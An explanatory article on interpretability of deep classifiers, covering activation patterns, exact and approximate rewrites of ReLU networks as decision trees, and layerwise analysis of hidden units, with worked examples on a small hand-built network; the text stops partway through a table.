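# How deep neural networks break a classification into internal decisions, and how training data shapes them

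## What happens inside a network when it classifies an input?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A deep neural network receives the input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer uses arithmetic to compute a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces one score per class. People design the layout of the layers, but a training procedure sets the numbers inside them, adjusting them in many small steps until the scores fit a collection of labelled examples. The network's builders can inspect every multiplication, but they usually can't say which distinctions the network draws on the way from input to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, the field that studies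 this problem, attributes the difficulty to the fact that people specify how a network learns, not what it learns.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of classifying a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels as a dog or a cat. Each pixel needs three values, for red, green and blue, so the input is 30,000 numbers. The task is to find a good map from these numbers to 0 for dog or 1 for cat.

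Each layer is made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In networks for images, many units are convolutional filters, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.

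Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, adding layers would not expand what a network can compute. Hanada substitutes one linear layer into the next and gets a single linear layer with different weights. Two layers of nonlinear units can express "one or the other but not both", but a linear unit can't, because it can only divide its inputs with a straight cut.

The last layer produces raw scores called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Softmax also preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit has the highest probability, and the network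 outputs that class.

Language models also classify, because they continue a text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and at each step compute a logit for every token in their vocabulary. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) describes this as classification over the entire vocabulary. The final step differs in that the software may either take the highest-scoring token or draw one at random according to the softmax probabilities (*Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

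### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units (hidden only in the sense that they sit between input and output), and one score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

s = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.5

The output is class A when s is positive and class B otherwise. One score is enough for two classes, because it amounts to giving A a logit of s and B a logit of 0. Here are two inputs worked through:

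| Input (x1, x2) | x1 − x2 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h2 | Activation pattern (h1, h2) | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | on, on | 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 | A |
| (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | off, on | 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | B |

A unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off when ReLU has turned the sum into zero. The activation pattern lists the state of every unit in the network. Once the pattern is known, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, because each on unit outputs its weighted sum and each off unit outputs zero. For any input with the pattern (on, on), the formula is s = 2.5 − x1 − 3·x2, and for any input with the pattern (off, on), it is s = 2.5 − 2·x1 − 2·x2.

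A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern. In the small network, the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1 cut the plane into four such regions, so a short decision tree can replace the network. The same definition applies with more inputs, and *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) uses it, describing each region as a convex polyhedron, which has flat sides. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) instead defines a region by the formula the network computes, so several patterns can merge into one region. This happens when ReLU zeroes out an entire layer and the states of other units no longer matter.

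### How training sets the weights

The weights above are hand-picked. In practice, weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. At (1, 0.25), the small network gives A a probability of 0.68, so the loss is 0.39 if the label is A and 1.14 if it is B.

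The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Hanada compares this to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by putting down a ball, letting it roll a little, stopping it, and repeating. The ball finds a low point, though not necessarily the lowest one.

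The calculation starts with the gradient for each logit. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that with softmax and cross-entropy, this gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If (1, 0.25) has the label A, the gradient for s is 0.68 − 1 = −0.32, so the score should rise. With a learning rate of 0.1, updating only the last line of the network changes the weight on h1 from 1 to 1.024, the weight on h2 from −2 to −1.992 and the constant from 0.5 to 0.532, which raises the score from 0.75 to 0.80. A full update also changes the weights inside h1 and h2 through backpropagation, which carries the gradient backwards layer by layer.

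A ReLU unit is adjusted only by the training examples that turn it on. The input (0.5, 1), for example, leaves h1 off. Because h1 is zero, the weight leading out of it gets no update from this example, and because the ReLU is flat there, the weights leading into it get none either. The example therefore trains only h2 and the constant. *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (Davel, Theunissen and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result for networks of any depth, where the units' on/off states determine which training examples contribute to each weight.

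Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent uses a new, small random batch of examples each time. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 60,000 training images and batches of 100, an epoch is 600 updates, and training usually runs for many epochs. The starting weights and the order of the examples are chosen at random, and a number called the seed determines both. Davel and colleagues trained their networks with three different seeds. Different seeds give different weights, and how far the resulting decisions agree has to be measured.

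A network with enough weights could memorise its training examples, so researchers measure accuracy on a test set that isn't used in training. They often keep a third portion of the data, the validation set, for choosing between designs, because picking the design that does best on the test set would fit the choice to that set. A network overfits when it learns accidental patterns that don't hold for new data. In Hanada's example, several Siberian huskies in the training set stand in front of snow, and the network can learn to classify pictures with snow as dogs. Training on random batches helps a little, because some batches contain no such pictures and the rule has no advantage on those. But if the huskies in the test set also stand in snow, testing won't expose the rule. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways,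 and that accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

This research repeatedly uses four image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits in ten classes, and *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) uses the customary split of 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced a harder replacement in the same format, with 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten equal categories. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of objects that might appear in an ordinary photograph. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives ImageNet's size as more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, from "sea snake" to "sandwich". ImageNet became the standard benchmark through an annual contest, first held in 2010, which Russakovsky,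 Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

### What counts as an internal decision

An internal decision is any distinction a network makes between inputs on the way to its output. Researchers have defined this loose notion more precisely in at least four ways.

The most literal kind of internal decision is a unit switching on. In the small network, h2 is on when x1 + x2 is above 1 and off otherwise, and finding this out requires no interpretation.

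Other researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, fur or a wheel. In the small network, h1 measures how far x1 exceeds x2, so the unit and the feature are the same thing. In large networks they often differ. Barez and colleagues report that single units commonly respond to several concepts with no evident connection, and that a feature may instead be a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activity across many units. They add that a feature must influence the output when someone turns it up or down, not merely accompany the concept. A circuit is a set of features, with the connections between them, that together carry out a recognisable piece of the computation.

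We can also ignore the units and ask which combinations of input parts affect the output. Suppose 0 means "absent" and 1 means "present". With both inputs absent, the small network's score is 0.5. Adding x1 alone raises it by 1, and adding x2 alone doesn't change it. If these effects simply added up, adding both inputs would raise the score by 1, but it actually lowers the score by 2. The difference of −3 is an interaction, an effect that can't be attributed to either input alone.

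Finally, researchers test at which layer the class becomes readable by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of individual layers. In the small network, the boundary between A and B bends where x1 equals x2, so no straight cut through the raw inputs separates the classes exactly. One layer later a straight cut does separate them exactly, because the score is a weighted sum of h1 and h2.

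These four kinds of decision need not coincide. The input (1, 0.6) has the same activation pattern as (1, 0.25), on, on, but its score is 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.3, which makes it a B, so inputs with the same pattern can fall in different classes. The interaction of −3 comes from two switches. Compared with x1 alone, adding x2 turns h1 off, which lowers the score by 1, and turns h2 on, which lowers it by 2. A probe may also detect information that the network never uses. Barez and colleagues warn that a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. Testing whether the network uses the information requires removing it and checking whether the output changes. Even an unchanged output is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy or have another route to the same result. A finding about one kind of decision is therefore weak evidence about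 the others.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The rule "A when x1 is larger than x2, otherwise B" fits both inputs in the table, but it doesn't correctly describe the small network. At (1, 0.6), x1 is larger, but the network outputs B. At (0.2, 0.3), x2 is larger, but both units are off, the score is 0.5, and the network outputs A.

In the terms of *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect how the model reaches its predictions. The clearest case is a system that writes justifications after the fact and was trained on ones that people wrote. Such a system learns to write justifications that sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing the two properties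 is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, worse than an unconvincing one.

Asking people whether an explanation is good doesn't show whether it is faithful to how the model works, since anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. Showing that explanations help people work isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when words were highlighted and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

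Evidence for why a network chose a class comes from intervention. Suppose we claim that the network put (0.5, 1) in class B because h2 was on. If we set h2 to zero and leave everything else alone, the score goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and the classification changes to A, which supports the claim. Researchers test explanations of large networks in the same way. They overwrite the activations of chosen units, or erase the words that an explanation marks as decisive, and check whether the output changes.

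Few explanations of a large network will pass every test of this sort. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations are approximations, so they lose information and will always differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than label it faithful or unfaithful. That seems right for explanations that simplify, but it doesn't apply to an exact rewriting, which reproduces the network's score on every input and can fail only by being too large for anyone to read.

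## Can a network be rewritten as a decision tree?

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each answer leads to another test until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the result. Every network built from ReLU units can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree, because each unit can serve as a test of whether its sum is positive. Together the answers form the input's activation pattern, and for all inputs with the same pattern, the network computes one linear formula.

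The small network from the previous section has two hidden units, so its tree has two tests above the leaves. Comparing x1 with x2 determines whether h1 is on, and comparing x1 + x2 with 1 determines whether h2 is on.

| x1 > x2? | x1 + x2 > 1? | Score s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.5 | always A |
| yes | no | x1 − x2 + 0.5 | always A |
| no | yes | 2.5 − 2·x1 − 2·x2 | A if x1 + x2 is below 1.25, otherwise B |
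| yes | yes | 2.5 − x1 − 3·x2 | A if x1 + 3·x2 is below 2.5, otherwise B |

The tree gives the same score as the network at every point of the plane, including (1, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.3), where the plausible rule "A when x1 is larger" failed.

The second test can be dropped if only the class is needed. If x1 is larger than x2 and their sum is at most 1, then x2 is below 0.5 and x1 + 3·x2 is below 2, so the last test in the table gives A. If x1 is not larger than x2, a sum of at most 1 is below 1.25, so the last test again gives A. The unit h2 still changes the score, but the line where it switches never touches the border between the classes.

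### The general construction

The same thing works in a network of any depth. Write W for the weights of a layer and b for its constants. For a given input, let D be a square table with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. Then ReLU(W·x + b) equals D·(W·x + b), and a network with two hidden layers computes

f(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

which multiplies out to

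f(x) = (W3·D2·W2·D1·W1)·x + (W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3).

While the activation pattern stays the same, D1 and D2 don't change, so the numbers in both brackets are fixed. The first bracket holds one weight per input for each class, and the second holds one constant for each class.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this to explain single predictions. Its method, OpenBox, runs an input through the network, records the state of every hidden unit and multiplies out the layers. The result is a linear classifier whose weights show which inputs raise or lower each class's score. Chu and colleagues wanted their explanations to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar for similar inputs. OpenBox is exact everywhere, but it guarantees consistency only within a linear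 region, where all inputs share one classifier. In the small network, the points (0.60, 0.59) and (0.59, 0.60) lie on opposite sides of the line x1 = x2. Their scores are almost equal, 0.13 and 0.12, but x2 has three times the weight of x1 for the first point and the same weight as x1 for the second.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) arranges the formulas into a tree. The first unit's test goes at the root, the second unit's test goes below both answers, and so on through the first layer. Each branch then corresponds to a different set of first-layer units being on, so the layers multiply out differently in each branch, and a unit in the second layer becomes a different test of the input in each one. The procedure repeats through the last hidden layer. With m hidden units, the full tree is m tests deep and has 2^m leaves.

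Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, proved that for every feedforward ReLU network there is a decision tree, with linear formulas at its leaves, that gives the same output on every input. They add that finding and storing all the regions remains a challenge.

Most of the usual building blocks can be rewritten this way. A convolutional filter becomes one test for each position in the picture, since it can be on in one corner and off in another. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, change the formulas, but the argument still holds. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values, becomes comparisons between pairs of values, six for a group of four.

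Networks with smooth activation functions are harder to rewrite as trees. Aytekin claims equivalence for any activation function, but a curve has infinitely many linear pieces, so even one smooth unit makes the tree infinitely wide. He concedes that such a tree may not be useful. Villani and McBurney show that layers that multiply two computed values don't reduce to linear formulas. Attention layers in language models do this multiplication, so the exact tree doesn't extend to them.

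### Building only the branches that data reach

By Aytekin's own count, a first layer of 64 units produces at least 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, get round this by leaving out every branch that no example in a chosen dataset reaches. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), works as follows:

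1. Make the root from the weights of the first layer, which apply directly to the input.
2. Run every example through the current layer and note which units are on. Added to the notes from earlier layers, this gives each example a partial activation pattern. Keep one copy of each pattern that occurs.
3. For each of these patterns, multiply out the weights so far and add a node that stores the pattern, the resulting weights and the examples that got there.
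4. Go on to the next layer. After the last one, put the final linear formula in each leaf and apply softmax, if the network uses it, separately.

The four inputs to the small network in the previous section, (1, 0.25), (0.5, 1), (1, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.3), produce only three on/off patterns, so RENTT would build three of the four leaves. A new input such as (0.6, 0.1) turns h1 on and leaves h2 off, and the tree has no path for it. RENTT can add one, but only if the network's original weights have been kept. The pruned tree matches the network exactly on the data used to build it. In Monke and colleagues' tests, the network and tree had the same error or accuracy on all nine datasets.

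Eight of those datasets were small, and the network for each had 12 hidden units, so a full tree would have 4,096 leaves. The pruned trees ranged from 39 nodes, for a network that had learned the absolute value of a number, to 398 nodes, for one that rated cars as acceptable or not.

The ninth task was to predict the type of forest on a patch of land from 54 measurements, using a dataset of 581,012 patches. The network had 96 hidden units and fewer than 6,000 weights and constants. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for every patch in the dataset.

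Monke and colleagues compared RENTT's speed with that of an exact algorithm that Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass published in 2020 for fully connected ReLU classifiers. On three of the small datasets, running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units raised to the power 1.3 to 1.5 for RENTT and 19 for the older algorithm. Extending the fitted lines to 10,000 hidden units gives 3 to 30 minutes for RENTT and about 10^49 years for the older algorithm.

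Nobody has run RENTT at that size. It would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory by the same extrapolation, and the test machine had 96. The three datasets are also small, with 150 to 1,728 examples. A pruned tree can't have more paths than examples, so a large image collection would limit its growth less. Monke and colleagues warn that image tasks may still be too big. They derive the conversion for convolutional networks, but their program handles only fully connected ones.

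### Does the tree open the black box?

Aytekin believes the equivalence will help address the black-box nature of networks. Villani and McBurney make the stronger claim that computing the tree lets us fully understand a network's global behaviour.

Rewriting a toy network as a decision tree can make what it learned easy to read. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute the square of a number between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, but many were impossible to reach. For example, one branch tested whether x was below 0.32 after an earlier test had established that it was below −1.16. Removing such branches left five leaves, each with a linear formula. These show that the network missed the symmetry of the square function, since the breakpoints on the left and right don't match. They also show that it uses the formula 3.47x − 2.83 for every x above 1, so for x = 5 it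 returns about 14.5 instead of 25. Test accuracy between −2.5 and 2.5 would not have revealed that error.

How far this carries over depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, 64 units correspond to 64 lines in a plane, which cut it into at most 2,081 pieces, so nearly all of the 2^64 patterns are impossible. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the geometry no longer excludes any of them. The 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 patterns, a tiny fraction of the total, but Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, point out that a trained network may produce a nearly unique pattern for each input. A tree with one leaf per image is a list of separate cases, and knowing why one image ended up in its leaf helps little in explaining another.

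Even a short path is hard to read. In an ordinary decision tree, a node tests one property, such as whether a petal is longer than 2.5 centimetres. In a tree made from a network, a node tests whether a weighted sum of all the inputs exceeds a threshold. For an MNIST digit, that sum has up to 784 terms, one for each pixel, and the path contains one such test for each hidden unit. Convolution makes each sum shorter but requires many more tests. Four filters of 5 by 5 pixels, applied at every position of an MNIST image, give 2,304 tests. After the first layer, the weights in a test are products of weights from several layers, and they change from branch to branch, so a reader can't work out what a unit means in one branch and apply that to the others.

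Monke and colleagues accept this, and describe their own trees as too complex to understand without further simplification. Rewriting a ReLU network as a tree shows that nothing about its computation is hidden in principle, but the weights already specify that computation completely. People lacked a description short enough to reason with, and the exact tree doesn't provide one, because for networks of practical size it is longer than the network.

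### Reading importance off the leaves

The description becomes shorter if we ignore the tests and look only at the leaf. The formula there gives each input a weight, and weight times value is that input's contribution to the score. Monke and colleagues call these contributions ground truth, since they come from the network's own numbers, and use them to judge three popular methods that estimate importance without looking inside the network. LIME varies the input slightly and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. SHAP adds a feature to various combinations of the others, with absent features set to a baseline, and averages the resulting changes in output. BreakDown fixes the features to their actual values one after another and records each change in the average prediction.

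On the absolute-value network, the leaf formulas had the correct slopes of −1 and 1. SHAP and BreakDown agreed with them apart from a constant shift of 0.5, but LIME's values formed plateaus that depended on its settings. On the real datasets, the relative difference between RENTT's contributions and those of the other three methods was 153 to 549 per cent for tasks that predict a number, and about 1,700 to over 10,000 per cent for classification.

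These figures don't measure how wrong LIME and SHAP are. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that the result of the comparison may depend on which one is preferred. They also included each method's constant term, which alone accounted for most of the gap on their simple test functions. Villani and McBurney show that if the input and every version of it with features set to the baseline lie in one linear region, a feature's SHAP value is exactly its leaf weight times its distance from the baseline. Apart from the choice of baseline, then, leaf formulas and exact SHAP values differ only when setting features to the baseline moves the input to another leaf.

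That happens easily, and the leaf formula can then mislead. At (1, 0.25) the small network's score is 2.5 − 1 − 0.75 = 0.75, so the leaf gives x1 a contribution of −1. Setting x1 to zero lowers the score to 0.5 instead of raising it to 1.75, as the leaf formula would imply, because both units switch off and a different formula applies. The contribution of −1 correctly describes how the score responds to small changes in x1, but not x1's overall effect on the result.

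Monke and colleagues also applied the three outside methods to a network and then to its tree, but the results of this check are harder to interpret. Since the network and tree give the same outputs, their importance values should agree apart from sampling noise. On several classification tasks, the values differed by more than 200 per cent. One explanation they offer is that most importances on these tasks are close to zero, which inflates relative differences. Another possibility is that LIME and SHAP feed the model artificial inputs, some of which may take paths that the pruned tree lacks.

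### Grouping the regions

Another way to shorten the tree is to merge leaves with similar patterns, as Cheng and colleagues do in REALM. The original network has too many leaves to merge directly, so they first train a "student" network with a single wide hidden layer, of 256 or 512 units, to imitate the original, or "teacher". Then they record the student's activation pattern for each training example and sort the patterns into a chosen number of groups, from 10 to 150 depending on the dataset. Each group gets its own linear model. To explain the sorting, they train a separate linear classifier to predict an example's group from its features.

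The table compares REALM with its teacher and a single linear model on three of the datasets. The figures for the first two datasets are typical error sizes, so lower is better. The figure for the third is the chance that a patch with a given forest type scores higher for that type than a patch without it, averaged over types.

| Task | Groups | One linear model | REALM | Teacher network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
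| Hourly bicycle rentals | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 |
| House prices in California | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 |
| Forest type | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 |

Much of the performance depends on the linear models. When Cheng and colleagues replaced each one with a constant (the group's average, or its mix of classes), results got worse on all six datasets they tested. Some groups also contain examples that look alike. On MNIST, one group contained strongly slanted 1s and another contained thin, upright 1s.

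Still, the gain in readability is smaller than one would expect from the number of groups. Cheng and colleagues penalised large weights, hoping to get short formulas, but the linear model kept about 2,290 of its 2,304 terms in the largest MNIST group and all 54 for the forest data. On images, the terms are outputs of convolutional filters that the student has learned, rather than pixels.

I think REALM is a good, readable predictor that takes structure from a network, but it is only weak evidence about how that network decides. Its groups come from the student. Cheng and colleagues fit the linear models to the correct labels, and use the teacher's answers only for artificial examples that they add to enlarge small groups in the datasets without images. The scores in the table measure how often REALM is right, not how often it agrees with the teacher or whether it does so for the same reasons.

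### From a tree to a logical circuit

*Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) describes an exact rewrite that keeps the network's class but not its score. It relies on ReLU outputting the larger of zero and the unit's sum. In the small network, h1 adds the larger of 0 and x1 − x2 to the score, while −2·h2 adds the smaller of 0 and −2·(x1 + x2 − 1). The score is positive if at least one number from the first pair (a logical OR) gives a positive total with both numbers from the second (a logical AND).

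Written out, the output is A if

- 0.5 is positive AND x1 + x2 is below 1.25, OR
- x1 − x2 + 0.5 is positive AND x1 + 3·x2 is below 2.5.

The condition that 0.5 is positive can be dropped because it always holds. The condition on x1 − x2 can be dropped too, because whenever it fails and x1 + 3·x2 is below 2.5, x1 + x2 is at most 1 and the first line already gives A. The whole classifier can therefore be stated exactly by a rule shorter than the tree: A if x1 + x2 is below 1.25 or x1 + 3·x2 is below 2.5.

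The saving can be large when the task is simple. On one artificial problem with two inputs, a network with about 700,000 parameters was equivalent to an OR of six linear classifiers. Snyder and Vishwanath found that adding layers gave the network more switching lines but didn't make the border between the classes more complicated. Only a line that crosses the border can bend it, and most of the extra lines ran alongside it without crossing, as h2's line does in the small network.

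The researchers also trained networks on MNIST to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The circuits were bigger, so they looked at the parts closest to the output and checked which digits made each part output true. The training labels only distinguished the two groups, yet individual digits nearly always appeared as intermediate steps.

One network had overfitted, with 100 per cent accuracy on the training images and 78 per cent on the test images. Its circuit contained a part that seemed to serve only to exclude 4s. The finished classifier put no 4s in the wrong half on the training set but misplaced 45 per cent of them on the test set, so the part had memorised the training 4s. Snyder and Vishwanath replaced the faulty part with a new network trained to tell 4s from the digits 5–9. This cut the share of misplaced 4s to 9 per cent and raised test accuracy to 83 per cent.

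The repair is better evidence than a tidy diagram because it tested the interpretation, and the prediction came true. The evidence is still limited because people chose the label "excludes 4s" by comparing outputs with known digits, the replacement part was an unexplained network, and the task was only to sort small greyscale images into two classes. A circuit for a harder problem might not have parts that people can name.

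### Trees that only approximate the network

Trees can be simpler if they only approximate the network. The most direct method is to train a tree to imitate the network's outputs, as Frosst and Hinton did in *Distilling a Neural Network into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). Other methods extract trees one layer at a time. Chu and colleagues object that a simpler model isn't guaranteed to be able to imitate a deep network, so there is always a gap between the explanation and what the network does. Two designs for image classifiers try to narrow this gap by building the tree from the network's own parts.

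In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2019), Zhang, Yang and colleagues train a network with an extra penalty that pushes each filter in the last convolutional layer to respond to a single part of an object, such as a bird's head. For each picture of the object, they use gradients to approximate the class score as a weighted sum of the filters' activity. The tree starts with one leaf per picture, each with its own weights. The algorithm repeatedly merges the most compatible nodes, so that nodes near the root describe how the network usually recognises the object and nodes further down describe special cases. People label the filters with part names, so the tree can show how much the head or the tail contributed to a score.

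This is far easier to read than a sum over pixels. Because it explains the network's own score, it should be judged by how well each node's formula reproduces that score. A leaf for one picture can match the network's score closely, but a node that covers hundreds of pictures has to average over their differences, so more general explanations fit less closely. The tree also leaves out everything below the last convolutional layer, including how a filter comes to detect a head. The network it describes was trained to be easy to explain and may work differently from one trained for accuracy alone.

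Neural-backed decision trees, which Wan, Dunlap and colleagues introduced in *NBDT: Neural-Backed Decision Trees* (2020), replace only a network's final layer. In an ordinary classifier, that layer holds a list of weights for each class. The method repeatedly groups classes with similar weights to form a tree with the classes as leaves. Each inner node gets the average of the weights below it, and at each split an input moves to the node with the higher score. On everyday objects, the first split often seems to separate animals from vehicles.

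Each node uses averaged weights, so its score is the average of the logits below it, leaving the constants aside. As a result, the tree can disagree with the network. Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 0 for dog, 4 for car and 3.5 for truck. The network outputs cat, but the tree compares an average of 2.5 for animals with 3.75 for vehicles, chooses vehicles and outputs car. To correct such disagreements, Wan and colleagues train the network further with a loss that rewards correct choices along the tree. They also offer a softer version that multiplies the probabilities along every path and picks the leaf with the highest result, but it no longer follows a single path. They report that after this training, accuracy matches or comes close to the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

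That accuracy was measured on a new network, retrained to suit its tree, so it doesn't show that the original network separated animals from vehicles first. The names of the inner nodes are also guesses that people have to test with more pictures. Aytekin's more basic objection is that when a tree replaces only the last layer, its features still come from an ordinary network. A person can judge whether the tree's choices look sensible, but the tree doesn't show how the network produced those features.

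## What does a single hidden unit decide?

An exact tree uses each hidden unit's on/off state as one test on a long path. We can also treat each unit as a small classifier and measure which classes it separates. Davel and colleagues did this for fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They describe each layer as a set of cooperating classifiers, none of which has to solve the whole task.

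One way to see what a hidden unit decides is to measure the share of each class's images that turn it on. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, most units in the first two layers came on for some images from several classes. Deeper in the network, a unit came on for nearly all the images of a class or for none of them. Such a unit makes a clean yes-no decision, but usually about a group of classes rather than a single class. For example, it may separate some of the digits from the rest.

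### From one pattern per image to one per class

To find out where this change happens, Davel and colleagues looked at the on/off pattern of one layer at a time. Take the N images of a class c and group them by the pattern they produce in layer l. If n images share a pattern, that pattern's share of the class is n/N. The entropy H and the perplexity P are then

H(c, l) = −Σ (n/N)·ln(n/N)

P(c, l) = e^H(c, l)

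where the sum runs over all the patterns that occur. Perplexity is an effective number of patterns. It equals 1 if all images of the class share one pattern, and N if every image has its own. Suppose a class has four images, of which two share a pattern and the other two have one each. The entropy is 1.04 and the perplexity 2.83, slightly below the actual count of three because one pattern is more common than the others.

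Both test sets contain about 1,000 images per class. In networks that were deep and wide enough for the task, the average perplexity in the first two layers was close to 1,000, so almost every image had its own pattern. In the later layers it was close to 1. The drop was steep, especially in wider networks, but more gradual for Fashion-MNIST than for the easier digits. Adding layers beyond the drop changed little, since the extra layers only passed on a code for the class.

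This helps explain why exact trees grow so large. Most of their branching comes from the early layers, and the later layers add few new distinctions.

Narrow networks had lower perplexity in their early layers and made more errors on the test set. Even 20 units allow about a million patterns, so a shortage of possible patterns can't be the reason. Davel and colleagues suggest that wider networks represent individual images in a way that generalises better, but they don't establish how.

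If the later patterns identify the class, the on/off states alone should be enough to classify an image. To test this, the researchers used the training images to estimate how often each unit is on for each class. Suppose a unit is on for 90 per cent of trousers and 5 per cent of shirts. Finding that unit on multiplies the odds of trousers over shirts by 18. The researchers multiplied such estimates across all units in a layer, treating the units as independent, to get a probability for each class. A second classifier used the units' weighted sums before ReLU, and a third used the on/off estimate for units that were off and the weighted sum for units that were on.

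On Fashion-MNIST, using a network with six hidden layers of 100 units each, the third classifier was the most accurate in the first layer. The size of a unit's sum therefore carried information in that layer that its on/off state lacked. In the later layers, all three classifiers had nearly the same accuracy, equal to or slightly above the network's own.

These classifiers work like probes. They show that the class can be predicted from the on/off states, but Davel and colleagues point out that the network doesn't compute the probabilities. They did not run an intervention test, which would replace the output of every active unit with a constant and run the remaining layers to see whether the answer changes.

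### Which examples change a unit's weights

A ReLU unit learns only from examples that turn it on, but those examples don't all count equally. Davel and colleagues wrote out the full update for a weight w that leads from unit k to unit j:

change in w = η · Σ over examples [ output of k · Σ over active paths (product of the weights along the path · (y − z)) ]

Here η is the learning rate, and the first sum covers only the training examples that turn on both k and j. An active path is a chain of on units from j to an output. At that output, y is the correct value and z is the network's value. With softmax and cross-entropy, z is the predicted probability, so y − z is the label minus the prediction.

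For the input (1, 0.25) with label A, the small network from the first section gives A a probability of 0.68, so the gap is 0.32. The only path from h1 to the score has a weight of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from x1 to h1 changes by 0.1 · 1 · 1 · 0.32 = 0.032, and the weight from x2 to h1 changes by a quarter of that, because x2 is 0.25. The path from h2 to the score has a weight of −2, so the weights from x1 and x2 to h2 change by −0.064 and −0.016. For this input, h1 gets larger and h2 gets smaller, and both changes raise the score for A.

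If the network had already given A a probability of 0.99, the gap would be 0.01 and all these changes would be about 30 times smaller. A unit's incoming weights therefore change mainly through examples that turn it on and that the network hasn't yet fitted. Because units start with different random weights, they turn on for different examples and in effect train on different parts of the data. A first-layer unit that no training example turns on gets no update.

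The units still do not learn independently. The gap depends on the output of the whole network, and the path weights belong to other units. The units cooperate in the sense that once some of them have fitted an example, it changes the others little, even if they would have handled it badly on their own.

### A tree for each layer

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, used the on/off patterns of hidden units to build trees that are much smaller than an exact rewriting of the network as a tree. For a chosen layer, they recorded which units were on for each training image and labelled each distinct pattern with its most common class. They then used a standard tree-building algorithm to predict the class from the units' states. Each test in the resulting tree checks whether one unit is on, whereas a test in an exact tree uses a weighted sum of the inputs.

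The table gives their averages over three seeds for MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units and 55,000 training images.

| Hidden layer | Distinct patterns | Tests in the tree | Tree's test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60 |
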